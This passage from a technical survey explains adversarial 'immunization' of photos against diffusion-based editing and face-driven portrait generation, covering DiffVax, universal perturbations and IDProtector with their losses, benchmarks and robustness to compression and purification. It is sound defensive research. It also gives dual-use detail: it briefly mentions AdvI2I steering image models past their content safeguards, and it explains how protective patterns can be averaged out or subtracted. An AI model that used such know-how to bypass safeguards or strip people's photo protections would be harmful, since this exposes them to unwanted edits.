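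On FLUX.2, VETO uses only the first double-stream block. With a budget of 4/255 and 100 gradient steps, it reduced the rate of successful edits from 81% to 3% over 300 test cases. With DeContext, 31% of edits still succeeded at 32/255, but DeContext ran for only an eighth of its usual steps. In a smaller test with 30 photos and 800 steps, DeContext reduced the success rate to 7% at 32/255. VETO matched that rate at 4/255, with far less visible change to the photo.

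Grebe and colleagues also tried suppression inside VETO, keeping everything else the same. On FLUX.2, this raised the share of successful edits by only 5 points, so lowering attention can work well in an early block after all. VETO fills the target with a noisy copy of the perturbed photo and sends the gradient back to the photo through that copy. Sending it through the context tokens instead had a larger effect, raising the share of successful edits by 19 points. On FIBO Edit, suppression raised the share by 19 points, and changing the gradient's route made no difference.

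VETO's perturbations also worked on a full-precision version of FLUX.2, where 6% of edits succeeded, and on a smaller model of the same family, where 4% did. But after JPEG compression, edits to photos protected at 4/255 succeeded at 99% of their normal rate. Computing the perturbation over randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies reduced this to 10% at 16/255, but GrIDPure still raised it to 53%, and the protected photos were visibly altered (an LPIPS of 0.42).

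The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) lists Flux-Guard as another approach for FLUX-style editors. Flux-Guard combines an attack on the latent with control of the sampling trajectory to protect faces.

### Is the encoder still the weak point?

Kontext also has an encoder, which may still contribute to DeContext's success. But DeContext seems to cause a different kind of damage from what Xue and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion, where the decoded latent already had the flaws of the finished edit. DeContext's outputs show a different person and few flaws, so the model is evidently not copying a distorted latent into the picture. A small shift in the latent may be enough to produce this result if it lowers the attention scores of the context tokens.

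Attacks on the encoder alone give contradictory results. On Kontext, PhotoGuard's encoder attack at 12/255 hardly reduced the number of successful edits. When Grebe and colleagues ran it on FLUX.2 with the same budget, successful edits fell from 81% to 12%. EditShield, which pushes the latent away from that of the clean photo, left 6% of edits successful at 8/255. On FIBO Edit, PhotoGuard left 32% of edits successful at 32/255, compared with 58% without a perturbation. The tests on Kontext and FLUX.2 used different photos, step sizes and numbers of steps, so the models alone may not explain the gap. Still, an encoder attack can work on a transformer editor, and on FLUX.2 it did better than DeContext with 100 steps.

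Kontext's autoencoder also reconstructs clean pictures much more accurately than Stable Diffusion's, with a PSNR of 31.1 against 25.0 in tests by Batifol and colleagues. That doesn't make it robust, since a perturbation can change a picture in directions in which clean pictures never vary. Decoding DeContext's perturbed latents would be a more direct test. If the decoded picture still showed the right person, that would mean the encoder had preserved the face and the transformer had lost it.

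## DiffVax: training a network to produce the perturbation

Almost every attack described so far computes the perturbation from scratch for each photo. At the speed of Copying-as-Defense, a website would need about 20 years on one graphics card to immunize a million uploads. A perturbation network is trained once on many photos and can then compute the perturbation for a new photo in a single pass.

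Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the edit fails, and $f_\theta$ the perturbation network with weights $\theta$. The usual problem and the new one are:

$$\underbrace{\delta^*(x)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta)}_{\text{solved again for every photo }x}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x+f_\theta(x))\big]}_{\text{solved once, over many photos}}$$

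PGD (left) adjusts the pixels of one photo, while training (right) adjusts the weights of a network. The trained network then computes the perturbation for a new photo $x$ as $f_{\theta^*}(x)$, without gradients or a copy of the editing model.

A trained network can outperform a search on a single photo in practice, because PGD stops after perhaps a hundred steps, short of the best solution, while the network's training uses many thousands of gradients. If the search did find the best solution under the same loss and budget, the network could at most match it on that photo, because the search can choose any perturbation the network could produce.

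### From classifiers to editors

The idea comes from attacks on classifiers. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network of a type then popular for translating one kind of image into another. It receives a photo and outputs a perturbation, which they shrink if it exceeds the budget:

$$\delta=f_\theta(x)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|f_\theta(x)\|_\infty}\right)$$

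Each training step adds $\delta$ to the photo, runs the classifier, and updates $\theta$ to increase the classifier's error on the correct label. The classifier's weights stay fixed. With a perturbation limit of 10 levels out of 255, the trained network changed the label that the classifier Inception-v3 gave to 98.3% of 50,000 test photos. It needed 0.28 milliseconds per photo, whereas a strong optimisation-based attack of the time could take several minutes.

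Poursaeed and colleagues also fooled networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and they left other tasks to future work. An image-editing model is a harder target for this kind of training, because the gradient must pass back through many denoising steps and there is no correct label to judge failure against.

In *DiffVax* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Ozden, Kara and colleagues consider someone who cuts a person out of a photo and has an inpainting model draw a new background. They count the edit as a failure if the background comes out black, which the perturbation should cause whatever the prompt. This definition of failure doesn't require an edit of the clean photo for comparison.

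### One training step

The perturbation network is a UNet++, a design from medical imaging with many connections between its early and late layers. Ozden and colleagues chose it over a plain U-Net because training was more stable. The editor is the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with frozen weights. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a photo $x$ of a person, a mask $M$ that is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and a prompt $c$ such as "a person in a fitness studio".
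2. Run the perturbation network on the photo and multiply its output by the mask, so that only the person changes. Add the result to the photo and clip the pixel values to the valid range: $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+M\odot f_\theta(x))$.
3. Measure how strong the perturbation is, as the average absolute change on the person:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\|(x'-x)\odot M\|_1}{\mathrm{sum}(M)}$$
4. Give the editor $x'$, the prompt and the reversed mask. It keeps the person and draws a new background.
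5. Measure how far the new background is from black, as its average pixel value:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}=\frac{\|G(x',c;\omega)\odot(1-M)\|_1}{\mathrm{sum}(1-M)}$$
6. Backpropagate $4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ through the editor into the perturbation network, and update the weights $\theta$.

The paper's appendix calls the editor a black box, but the last step is impossible without the editor's weights.

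The photos come from a collection of 1,000 pictures of people, made for research on clothing. A segmentation model drew the masks, and ChatGPT wrote the prompts, which all ask for new backgrounds. Ozden and colleagues trained on 800 of the photos for 350 passes, which took about 22 hours on one data-centre graphics card, or about 0.28 seconds per photo per pass. A full edit and its gradient would normally take longer, so the editor probably ran only a few denoising steps during training.

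DiffVax has no fixed budget for how much each pixel can change. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ penalises the average change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest change little. The average change was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.003 for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and 0.005 for DiffusionGuard, both run with a budget of 16/255. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level out of 255. If every value changed by that little, rounding would erase the perturbation when the photo was saved as an ordinary file, so the changes that survive must be larger and concentrated in some of the pixels. The low average therefore doesn't show that DiffVax stays within 16/255 at every pixel.

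The perturbation network never receives the prompt. To test whether it needs to, Ozden and colleagues trained it three times, each time on one photo with 100 prompts. The results were nearly identical for 75 of those prompts and 75 new ones.

Replacing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ with a different loss trains the network for another purpose. AdvI2I (2024) trained such a network to steer image-to-image models towards content that their safeguards should block.

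### Results on new photos

The main test used 75 photos and prompts that the network had not seen in training. A lower CLIP score again means a more successful attack. The first row belongs to a network trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ alone. It hardly changes the photo and can stand in for having no protection:

| Method | SSIM of edits | CLIP score of edits | SSIM of perturbed photo | Seconds per photo |
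|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the edit loss | 0.932 | 32.3 | 0.999 | – |
| Random noise | 0.585 | 31.6 | 0.903 | – |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.565 | 30.9 | 0.956 | 207 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.523 | 29.3 | 0.979 | 912 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.556 | 27.1 | 0.966 | 131 |
| DiffVax | 0.526 | 24.2 | 0.989 | 0.07 |

DiffVax and PhotoGuard's diffusion attack perform about equally well on SSIM, and neither does much better than random noise. They differ more on the CLIP score, which DiffVax lowers by about 8 points and the diffusion attack by 3. This measure favors DiffVax, though, because the prompts describe backgrounds and DiffVax is trained to black them out.

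The network works nearly as well on new photos and prompts as on those in its training set, where edits of the protected photos had an SSIM of 0.510 and a CLIP score of 23.1. The perturbations still disrupted the edits when the sampler or the number of denoising steps (10 to 40) changed.

In a survey, 67 people ranked five versions of each of 20 edits, from the worst match to the prompt to the best. DiffVax had an average rank of 1.64, compared with 2.63 for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and 3.33 for its encoder attack. The paper's first version, *Optimization-Free Image Immunization Against Diffusion-Based Editing*, reports the same averages, but its network was weaker and left a CLIP score of 26.7, so the survey probably tested that earlier network. The survey didn't include DiffusionGuard.

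### JPEG, denoising and other editors

DiffVax loses less than the other methods when somebody processes the photo before editing it. This table gives CLIP scores on the new photos. IMPRESS is a purifier designed to remove protective perturbations:

| Method | No processing | Denoising network | JPEG | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 29.3 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| DiffusionGuard | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
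| DiffVax | 24.2 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 25.3 |

JPEG compression returns edits of PhotoGuard-protected photos to the level of unprotected ones, at about 32. DiffVax keeps roughly three quarters of its effect under JPEG and more than half under the denoiser. IMPRESS removes little of DiffVax's effect and damages the photo, lowering its SSIM against the original to 0.64.

Ozden and colleagues explain this by saying that DiffVax's perturbations are smooth while PhotoGuard's are fine-grained, and that JPEG and denoisers mainly remove fine grain. Their example images support this, but their account of why DiffVax's are smooth is less convincing. They credit the noise loss, but it only adds up absolute changes, so it doesn't favor smooth patterns over grainy ones. Elsewhere in the appendix, they praise the UNet++ for producing precise high-frequency, or fine-grained, perturbations. The smoothness may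 instead come from training on many photos, since a fine pattern tuned to the details of one photo would help little on another. None of these tests used a pixel diffusion model, the kind of purifier that removed every perturbation Xue and Chen scored.

There is less evidence on other editors. For InstructPix2Pix, the paper shows only example pictures, in which DiffVax blocks added hats and necklaces, new backgrounds and changes of style. On an editor that the paper calls MagicBrush, the CLIP score was 22.2 for DiffVax and 25.6 for PhotoGuard, with equally visible perturbations. MagicBrush is a dataset of edits, so the editor was presumably a model fine-tuned on it.

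Ozden and colleagues tested the network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against Stable Diffusion 2.0. Edits of images protected by DiffVax had a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 32.0 for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and 31.7 for DiffusionGuard. DiffVax therefore keeps some of its protection, while the per-image methods lose nearly all of theirs. The paper calls the method model-agnostic, which is true of the training procedure but not of a trained network. Its first version lists the need to train separately for each editing tool as a limitation.

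DiffVax also has limitations on the editing model it was trained against. It can fail on scenes with several small objects, such as a group of birds, or when a user edits with a mask much smaller than the protected region. The perturbation is sometimes visible in smooth areas of a photo.

In a less favourable independent test, *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* ran DiffVax on 30 inpainting pictures from ten classes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the LPIPS between clean and perturbed edits was 0.357 for DiffVax, 0.448 for DiffusionGuard and 0.556 for AdvPaint, a per-image attack on the attention layers of inpainting models. DiffVax also had the lowest LPIPS of the three on DiffusionGuard's own benchmark. Its low scores may be partly because eight of the ten classes are animals or vehicles, while DiffVax was trained on photos of people. Its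 perturbations may also have been fainter than the others, but the paper doesn't report how visible they were. On an inpainting model from the FLUX family, which none of the three methods had used, DiffusionGuard's LPIPS fell to 0.317 and DiffVax's rose to 0.413. This again suggests that a network trained on many photos produces perturbations that depend less on one model.

### The 250,000-fold speedup

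Both versions of the paper put the speedup at 250,000, without a calculation. The published times give other figures. For a single photo, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack takes 911.6 seconds and DiffVax 0.07 seconds:

$$\frac{911.6}{0.07}\approx13{,}000$$

For a set of four videos with 64 frames each, the times are 64 hours and 0.739 seconds:

$$\frac{64\times3600}{0.739}\approx312{,}000$$

The two ratios differ because DiffVax takes less time per video frame than per photo. PhotoGuard takes about the same time for each, since 256 frames at 911.6 seconds per frame come to about 64 hours. DiffVax needs 2.9 milliseconds per frame, compared with 70 for a single photo, perhaps because it processes many frames together or because the single-photo time includes some fixed overhead. The figure of 250,000 lies between the two ratios, closer to the one for video.

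The speedup also depends on the running time of the method DiffVax is compared with. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports 212 seconds for the diffusion attack with 100 steps, 8 seconds for the encoder attack and 0.08 seconds for DiffVax. DiffVax is therefore about 2,700 times as fast as the diffusion attack and 100 times as fast as the encoder attack.

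Training takes 22 hours, however many photos the network later processes. In that time, by Ozden and colleagues' measurements, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack could process 87 photos and DiffusionGuard about 600. Someone with a few holiday pictures would not save time by training a network, although they could use one that somebody else has trained. A photo-sharing site would make up the training time almost at once.

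### One perturbation for every photo

A perturbation network still has to run on every photo, and DiffVax takes more than 5 GB of graphics memory to do so. The limiting case is a network that ignores its input and always returns the same pattern. Then the network is unnecessary, and only the pattern remains:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\big]$$

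A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that can be added to many different images. Protecting a photo then means adding one stored array of numbers, which a phone can do. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues had already used one perturbation to attack autoencoders across a whole test set. *Universal Image Immunization* (February 2026) applies the idea to photo editing.

Its perturbation makes the editor treat every photo as a picture of something else, such as a tiger. The method works on the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Let $A_\ell(x,c)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for photo $x$ and prompt $c$. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

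$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}=\sum_\ell\big\|A_\ell(x+\delta,\,c_{\text{tiger}})-A_\ell(x_{\text{tiger}},\,c_{\text{tiger}})\big\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}=-\sum_\ell\big\|A_\ell(x+\delta,\,c)-A_\ell(x,\,c)\big\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$ injects the foreign meaning by pushing the perturbed photo to produce the same responses under the prompt "tiger" as a real picture of a tiger. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ suppresses the photo's own meaning by pushing the responses to its true caption $c$ away from those of the unperturbed photo. Injection had a larger effect than suppression. The LPIPS between clean and perturbed edits was 0.585 with injection alone, 0.490 with suppression alone and 0.606 with both.

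Applying the same losses to the attention weights instead of the layer's output gave only 0.550. The weights determine which words each position draws on, but the output also contains the information those words contribute.

The training used 10,000 captioned pictures from the web, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The number of pictures had a fairly small effect. Training on ten pictures gave an LPIPS of 0.517, and training on a thousand gave 0.575. A version trained on random jigsaw patterns instead of photos reached 0.557.

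The main test had 500 generated pictures with two prompts each, edited at a strength of 0.8. The table also includes Semantic Attack, a per-image method that disturbs attention weights, and FastProtect, a method from 2025. FastProtect lies between a perturbation network and a single pattern. It prepares several perturbations in advance and mixes them to suit each photo, then scales the result to keep it hard to see. "Similarity to source" compares CLIP features of the edit with those of the original photo, and is 0.744 without protection:

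| Method | Budget | LPIPS of edits | Similarity to source | LPIPS of perturbed photo | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 16/255 | 0.584 | 0.677 | 0.471 | 8 s |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 16/255 | 0.552 | 0.662 | 0.428 | 212 s |
| Semantic Attack | 16/255 | 0.490 | 0.705 | 0.301 | 56 s |
| FastProtect | 22/255 | 0.451 | 0.702 | 0.360 | 0.04 s |
| Universal, trained on jigsaw patterns | 10/255 | 0.557 | 0.685 | 0.316 | about 0 |
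| Universal | 10/255 | 0.606 | 0.673 | 0.355 | about 0 |

The universal perturbation changes the edits most as measured by LPIPS, and it uses the smallest budget and needs no computation per photo. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does slightly better on similarity to the source. On a set of real photos, the encoder attack nearly matches the universal perturbation on LPIPS (0.605 against 0.609) and removes a little more of the source, but its perturbations are considerably more visible.

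FastProtect comes last on LPIPS despite its larger budget, but its developers designed it to poison fine-tuning on someone's pictures, and this test measures how well it disrupts a single edit. The paper gave it a budget of 22/255 because its scaling step makes perturbations fainter. At that budget, its perturbations were about as visible as the universal perturbation. It needs only 0.77 GB of graphics memory, or it can run on an ordinary processor in 2.8 seconds per photo.

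### What a looser fit costs

A universal perturbation can beat per-image attacks here without contradicting the rule that a search on one photo can always match a shared solution, because the methods optimise different losses and the per-image attacks ran for only 100 steps. The table therefore shows that injecting a meaning is a good objective, not that fitting the perturbation to a photo is useless. Running PGD on the injection and suppression losses for each photo would show how much effectiveness is lost by sharing one pattern. DiffVax's evaluation also doesn't include PGD on DiffVax's own loss. A comparison of this kind exists for IDProtector, a perturbation network that attacks face encoders.

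Poursaeed and colleagues come closest to such a test for universal perturbations. They trained networks that adapt to each photo and also single patterns, with similar losses and the same budget of 10 levels. Each figure is the share of photos for which the attack succeeded, except in the last row, where it is the share of pixels that received the chosen label:

| Goal | Fitted by a network | One pattern for all |
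|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, VGG-16 | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Any wrong label, VGG-19 | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| Any wrong label, Inception-v3 | 98.3% | 82.7% |
| A chosen label, Inception-v3 | 89.1% | 52.0% |
| A chosen label for every pixel of a street scene | 96.3% | 92.1% |

On VGG-16, the single pattern outperformed the network. The network could have learned to output that pattern, so training evidently did not find the best network. The loss from using one pattern for all images was largest when the attacker wanted one particular label. It also depended on the perturbation budget. For street scenes, the loss fell from 7.5 percentage points at a budget of 5 levels to 1 point at 20 levels.

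Why a specific goal suffers can be seen in a simplified encoder. Suppose it were exactly linear, so that a perturbation shifted every photo's latent by the same amount:

$$\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)=\mathcal{E}(x)+J\delta$$

PhotoGuard's encoder attack aims to move every photo's latent to the same target $z_{\text{targ}}$, which requires a different shift for each photo. If the encoder were linear, a shared pattern would shift every latent by the same amount, so it could at best move the *average* latent to the target. Each photo would keep the difference from the average that makes it recognisable. A shared pattern could therefore add something foreign to a photo but not erase what is already there. Real encoders are not linear, but the results are consistent with this argument. When *Universal Image Immunization* made both attacks universal, the encoder attack's LPIPS fell from 0.584 to 0.452,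 while that of Semantic Attack, which has no fixed target latent, fell only from 0.490 to 0.465. Both universal versions also had a smaller budget, 10/255 instead of 16/255. A shared pattern is better suited to injecting a tiger, because that means adding content to the photo.

A shared pattern is also harder to hide. PGD and perturbation networks can put strong changes into hair or foliage and spare a clear sky, while a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image, whatever it contains. By LPIPS, the universal perturbation was more visible at 10/255 than Semantic Attack at 16/255 (0.355 against 0.301). In a survey of 20 people, participants marked the universal perturbation as conspicuous in 38% of votes and Semantic Attack in 27%. They also rated the universal perturbation much better at disrupting edits, with a mean score of 3.86 out of 5 against 2.25.

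A pattern can fail completely on a photo when the meaning it injects is too close to the photo's own. For example, the tiger perturbation can fail on a photo of a bear, and one built around the footballer Ronaldo can fail on a picture that resembles him. Keeping several patterns with different targets and choosing among them would avoid this, but would mean looking at each photo again. With inpainting, the pattern sometimes fails when the region to be redrawn is very large or very small.

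Purification weakens universal perturbations too. After GrIDPure, the similarity between edits and source photos rose from 0.673 to 0.717, more than half of the way to the unprotected value of 0.744. PhotoGuard's two attacks had similar values after purification, so using the same pattern for every image didn't make it noticeably easier to purify.

The more serious danger is that someone learns the pattern and subtracts it. Anyone who has both the original and the perturbed version of one photo can find the pattern by subtracting one from the other. Even without an original, averaging many protected photos would reveal the pattern, because it is the same in all of them. Suppose the brightness at a given pixel varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 60 levels. In an average over 3,600 photos, that variation shrinks to $60/\sqrt{3600}=1$ level, while the pattern keeps its full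 strength of up to 10 levels. The paper proposes training many different patterns, which is possible even for a single target. However, each pattern requires another training run and becomes easier to recover the more photos it protects.

A perturbation network reveals less, because its output changes with the photo and averaging over photos blurs it. But if the network is leaked, or a service lets anyone run it, an editor could feed it the protected photo $x'$. The perturbation is faint, so the network would probably return nearly the same output as for the original photo, and subtracting that output, $x'-f_\theta(x')$, would nearly recover the clean photo. PGD can't be exploited this way, because it stores no function that maps a photo to its perturbation.

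## IDProtector: misleading the face encoders behind portrait generators

Photo editors take in the whole photo, as pixels or as a latent, but portrait generators reduce the face to a list of numbers. They use this list, together with a prompt, to draw the same person in a new scene, so changing the numbers can change who appears in the picture. In *IDProtector*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to perturb photos so that these numbers change. They also ran PGD on the same objective, so their results show how much less effective the faster network is.

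### From a photo to a face vector

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *InstantID*, built a portrait generator that needs a single photo and no fine-tuning. It processes the photo as follows:

1. A detector finds the face and five points on it: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale and skew an image, moves these points to standard positions. The result is an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels.
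3. A face-recognition network turns the crop into one vector.
4. The vector enters Stable Diffusion XL through added attention layers, as in IP-Adapter, and through IdentityNet, a trained copy of part of the U-Net that adds its outputs to the original's. IdentityNet also receives the five points, as a rough map of where to draw the face.

The recognition network is ArcFace, which Deng (2018) introduced. Its training compares faces by the angle between their vectors and requires a margin between different people, so the cosine of that angle is the natural measure of identity similarity. Two photos of the same person score high, and photos of two unrelated people usually score near 0.

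Wang and colleagues chose a recognition network over CLIP because CLIP learned from captions that only loosely match their images, so its features mostly capture things like composition, style and colour. Other portrait generators use CLIP. IP-Adapter, by Ye and colleagues, uses the single vector that CLIP computes for the whole picture, and its variant IP-Adapter-Plus uses features of individual patches, which preserve more of the face. *PhotoMaker* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) retrained some layers of CLIP's image encoder on photos of people. PhotoMaker merges the encoder's output with the text vector for a word such as "man" or "woman" and puts the result in that word's place in the prompt. The model's ordinary text attention then brings the face into the picture.

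### An attack that leaves out the denoiser

Write $h$ for the face encoder, including alignment. The generated portrait is $G(h(x),c;\omega)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $\omega$ stands for the random numbers, as before. Apart from InstantID's five points, the photo affects the portrait only through $h(x)$. An attacker can therefore ignore $G$ and solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)$$

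Attacking a face encoder is much easier than attacking an editor. The face vector doesn't depend on the prompt or the random numbers, so the attacker doesn't have to average over them. The attacker also doesn't have to pass gradients through a denoiser. The task is similar to fooling a classifier, because there is one fixed network and a single number that measures success.

The generator also uses the same altered vector at every denoising step, and no added noise masks the change. If the vector resembles that of another face, the denoiser receives an ordinary input and can draw a clean portrait of a stranger, but flaws are more likely if the vector doesn't resemble that of any face. The example pictures from Song and colleagues show both outcomes.

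### The perturbation network

IDProtector first resizes the photo to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a small vision transformer. The transformer divides the resized photo into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, relates them to one another through attention, and outputs a change for each colour value, scaled to lie within the budget. IDProtector then enlarges this pattern of changes to the photo's original size and adds it to the photo.

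The transformer receives two masks along with the photo's three colour channels. The face mask marks the part of the photo that InstantID's alignment keeps, and the other marks the part that CLIP's centre crop keeps. The face mask was essential because without it the network also had to learn where the face was, and similarity under ArcFace stalled at around 0.5 during training.

Song and colleagues chose which features to attack by three rules:

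- Every path from the photo to a generator must pass through at least one attacked feature.
- The feature should come as early as possible, so that the gradient has a short way back to the photo.
- It should be dense in meaning, because a huge array of loosely informative numbers is hard to move.

The last two rules conflict. CLIP's last hidden layer comes early enough to affect all three CLIP-based generators, but it holds 257 vectors of 1,280 numbers, about 329,000 in all. Song and colleagues judged it too hard to optimise and instead attacked a separate, later feature for each generator. These features have between 1,024 and 12,288 numbers, according to the supplement to *IDProtector* (2025).

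Attacking the later features instead of CLIP's second-to-last hidden layer made a large difference only with PhotoMaker, where it reduced identity similarity from 0.134 to 0.005. Similarity barely changed with IP-Adapter (0.047 to 0.042) and IP-Adapter-Plus (0.075 to 0.074).

The training loss adds up the similarities between clean features $e_i$ and perturbed features $e_i'$ for the four generators, with weights $\alpha_i$, and penalises visible changes:

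$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\alpha_i\cos(e_i,e_i')+\beta_1\|\delta\|_1+\beta_2\|\delta-\mathrm{clip}_{\pm\epsilon}(\delta)\|_1$$

The last term penalises only the part of a change that exceeds the budget. Training ran in three stages, with budgets of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.035 (about 9/255). PhotoMaker had more than half the total weight in every stage, while InstantID had 1/37 in the first stage and 1/14 in the last.

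Alignment needed special treatment. Computing the alignment matrix $A$ at every training step would be slow, so Song and colleagues computed it once per photo. A perturbation can slightly shift the detected eyes and mouth, however, and then the real crop differs from the one used in training. They therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the matrix:

$$\tilde p'=(A+N(0,\sigma I))\,\tilde p$$

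Here $\tilde p$ is a point in the photo and $\tilde p'$ is its position in the crop. Only the InstantID part of the loss includes this jitter, but Song and colleagues report that it also made the perturbation more robust for the other generators.

They trained on 190,000 uncropped photos from CelebA for ten days on four data-centre graphics cards.

### What the network gives up to PGD

The main test used 50 CelebA photos outside the training set and five prompts, with a budget of 9/255. Each entry for a generator in this table is the ArcFace similarity between the original person and the generated face:

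| Protection | IP-Adapter | IP-Adapter-Plus | PhotoMaker | InstantID | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.775 | – |
| PhotoGuard | 0.152 | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.758 | 23.3 |
| AdvDM | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.255 | 0.757 | 51.9 |
| IDProtector, network | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.231 | 0.173 |
| IDProtector's objective, PGD | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.094 | −0.166 | 4,089 |

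The InstantID column matters most because the other three generators hardly preserve identity even without protection. A similarity of 0.775 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between face vectors, 0.231 to 77 degrees and −0.166 to 100 degrees. The negative similarity under PGD means that the generated faces were less similar to the original than an unrelated person's face would typically be.

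The network is about 24,000 times as fast as PGD. It achieves 58% of PGD's reduction in similarity under InstantID and 75% to 83% under the other three generators. The larger gap under InstantID may partly reflect InstantID's low weight in the network's training loss. PGD's result under PhotoMaker is uncertain because a detector found a face in only 11% of the outputs, compared with 66% without protection, and the similarity of 0.094 covers only that 11%.

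PGD's perturbations were also slightly harder to see, with a PSNR of 32.9 compared with 32.2 for the network's. PGD could protect about 850 photos in the graphics-card time used to train the network, if the hardware was comparable.

The network did almost as well on 50 photos from another collection, VGG Face, where it reduced similarity under InstantID from 0.764 to 0.232. Ordinary image processing did little to weaken the protection. On CelebA, similarity under InstantID was 0.241 after JPEG compression at quality 85, 0.216 after cropping off up to a fifth of the photo, and 0.252 after adding noise. Cropping is an easy test under InstantID, because alignment crops the photo to the face anyway, and JPEG compression at quality 85 is mild. Enlarging the pattern from 224 by 224 pixels to fit a 512 by 512 photo probably helps it survive compression, because it makes the pattern fairly smooth.

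All these similarity scores come from ArcFace, the same network that the attack targets. The comparison uses the clean original photo, so the perturbation does not directly distort the scores. But a generator that receives an altered ArcFace vector will tend to draw a face that ArcFace scores as different, while other recognition networks, or people, may still recognize the person.

### Why PhotoGuard leaves the person recognisable

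PhotoGuard works through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but InstantID never passes the photo through that autoencoder. However far the perturbation moves the photo's latent, it won't affect the portrait unless it also moves the face vector. A pattern whose signs match the autoencoder's weights won't necessarily match ArcFace's. For ArcFace, the pattern is closer to the random signs in the toy encoder, whose contributions mostly cancelled.

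In *DLADiff*, Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured the face vector directly. They perturbed portraits with four methods designed to protect against fine-tuning, including Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using a budget of 7/255. The face vectors of the clean and perturbed photos still had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, and faces generated by InstantID had a similarity of about 0.61 to 0.62 to the original. Mist is a good proxy for PhotoGuard here because both move the latent toward that of a target picture.

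Jia and colleagues then added a second perturbation, computed with PGD on several face encoders, under a budget of 11/255. They apply it to the aligned face and transform it back into the photo, adding random noise to the alignment matrix as IDProtector does. On CelebA-HQ portraits, similarity to the original fell to 0.091 for the face vector and to 0.049 for InstantID's output. The second perturbation's larger budget gives it an advantage in the comparison, but can hardly explain so large a gap. Their search stops once the similarity drops below a threshold, which may be why the similarity did not fall far below zero as it did for Song and colleagues.

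The size of the photo matters too. In tests by Song and colleagues, AdvDM reduced IP-Adapter's similarity by 11% on CelebA photos of 512 by 512 pixels, but by 27% on VGG Face photos of 224 by 224. CLIP takes 224 by 224 images, so larger photos have to be shrunk first, which averages away part of a fine pattern. Perturbations aimed at a diffusion model can therefore also disturb a face encoder somewhat, especially on small photos.

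### Generators outside the training set

Song and colleagues tested the trained network on eight more generators, two of them commercial services with secret weights:

| Generator | Similarity, clean photo | Similarity, perturbed photo |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-FaceID | 0.565 | 0.153 |
| IP-Adapter-FaceID-Plus | 0.644 | 0.217 |
| IP-Adapter-FaceID-Portrait | 0.129 | 0.052 |
| IP-Adapter-FaceID-SDXL | 0.523 | 0.132 |
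| StoryMaker | 0.572 | 0.193 |
| IP-Adapter for FLUX | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Midjourney (commercial) | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Jing Gou (commercial) | 0.672 | 0.131 |

The generators were new to the network, but most of their encoders were of familiar types. IP-Adapter-FaceID uses ArcFace, and StoryMaker uses both ArcFace and CLIP. The result for Jing Gou is the most impressive because the service preserves identity well from a clean photo but loses most of it after the attack. Its encoder may resemble ArcFace, which would make the attack transfer more easily. Midjourney's similarity halved but was low from the start. The FLUX adapter hardly reproduced the person even from a clean photo, so its result provides little evidence about the attack.

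The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes these results as evidence of transfer to the services tested, but not to commercial generators in general. It also classifies IDProtector's robustness evidence as covering only routine processing, so the effect of a purifier remains an open question. Targeted Ensemble Defense, a related method in the survey, attacks IP-Adapter Plus and PhotoMaker, among others, and its protection weakened under purification.

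### A later attack adds the denoiser

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, tested IDProtector on several newer generators and proposed a per-photo attack called IDGuardian. Its first part resembles IDProtector's objective. It minimises the similarity between clean and perturbed features in two encoders, CLIP and FaceNet, another face-recognition network:

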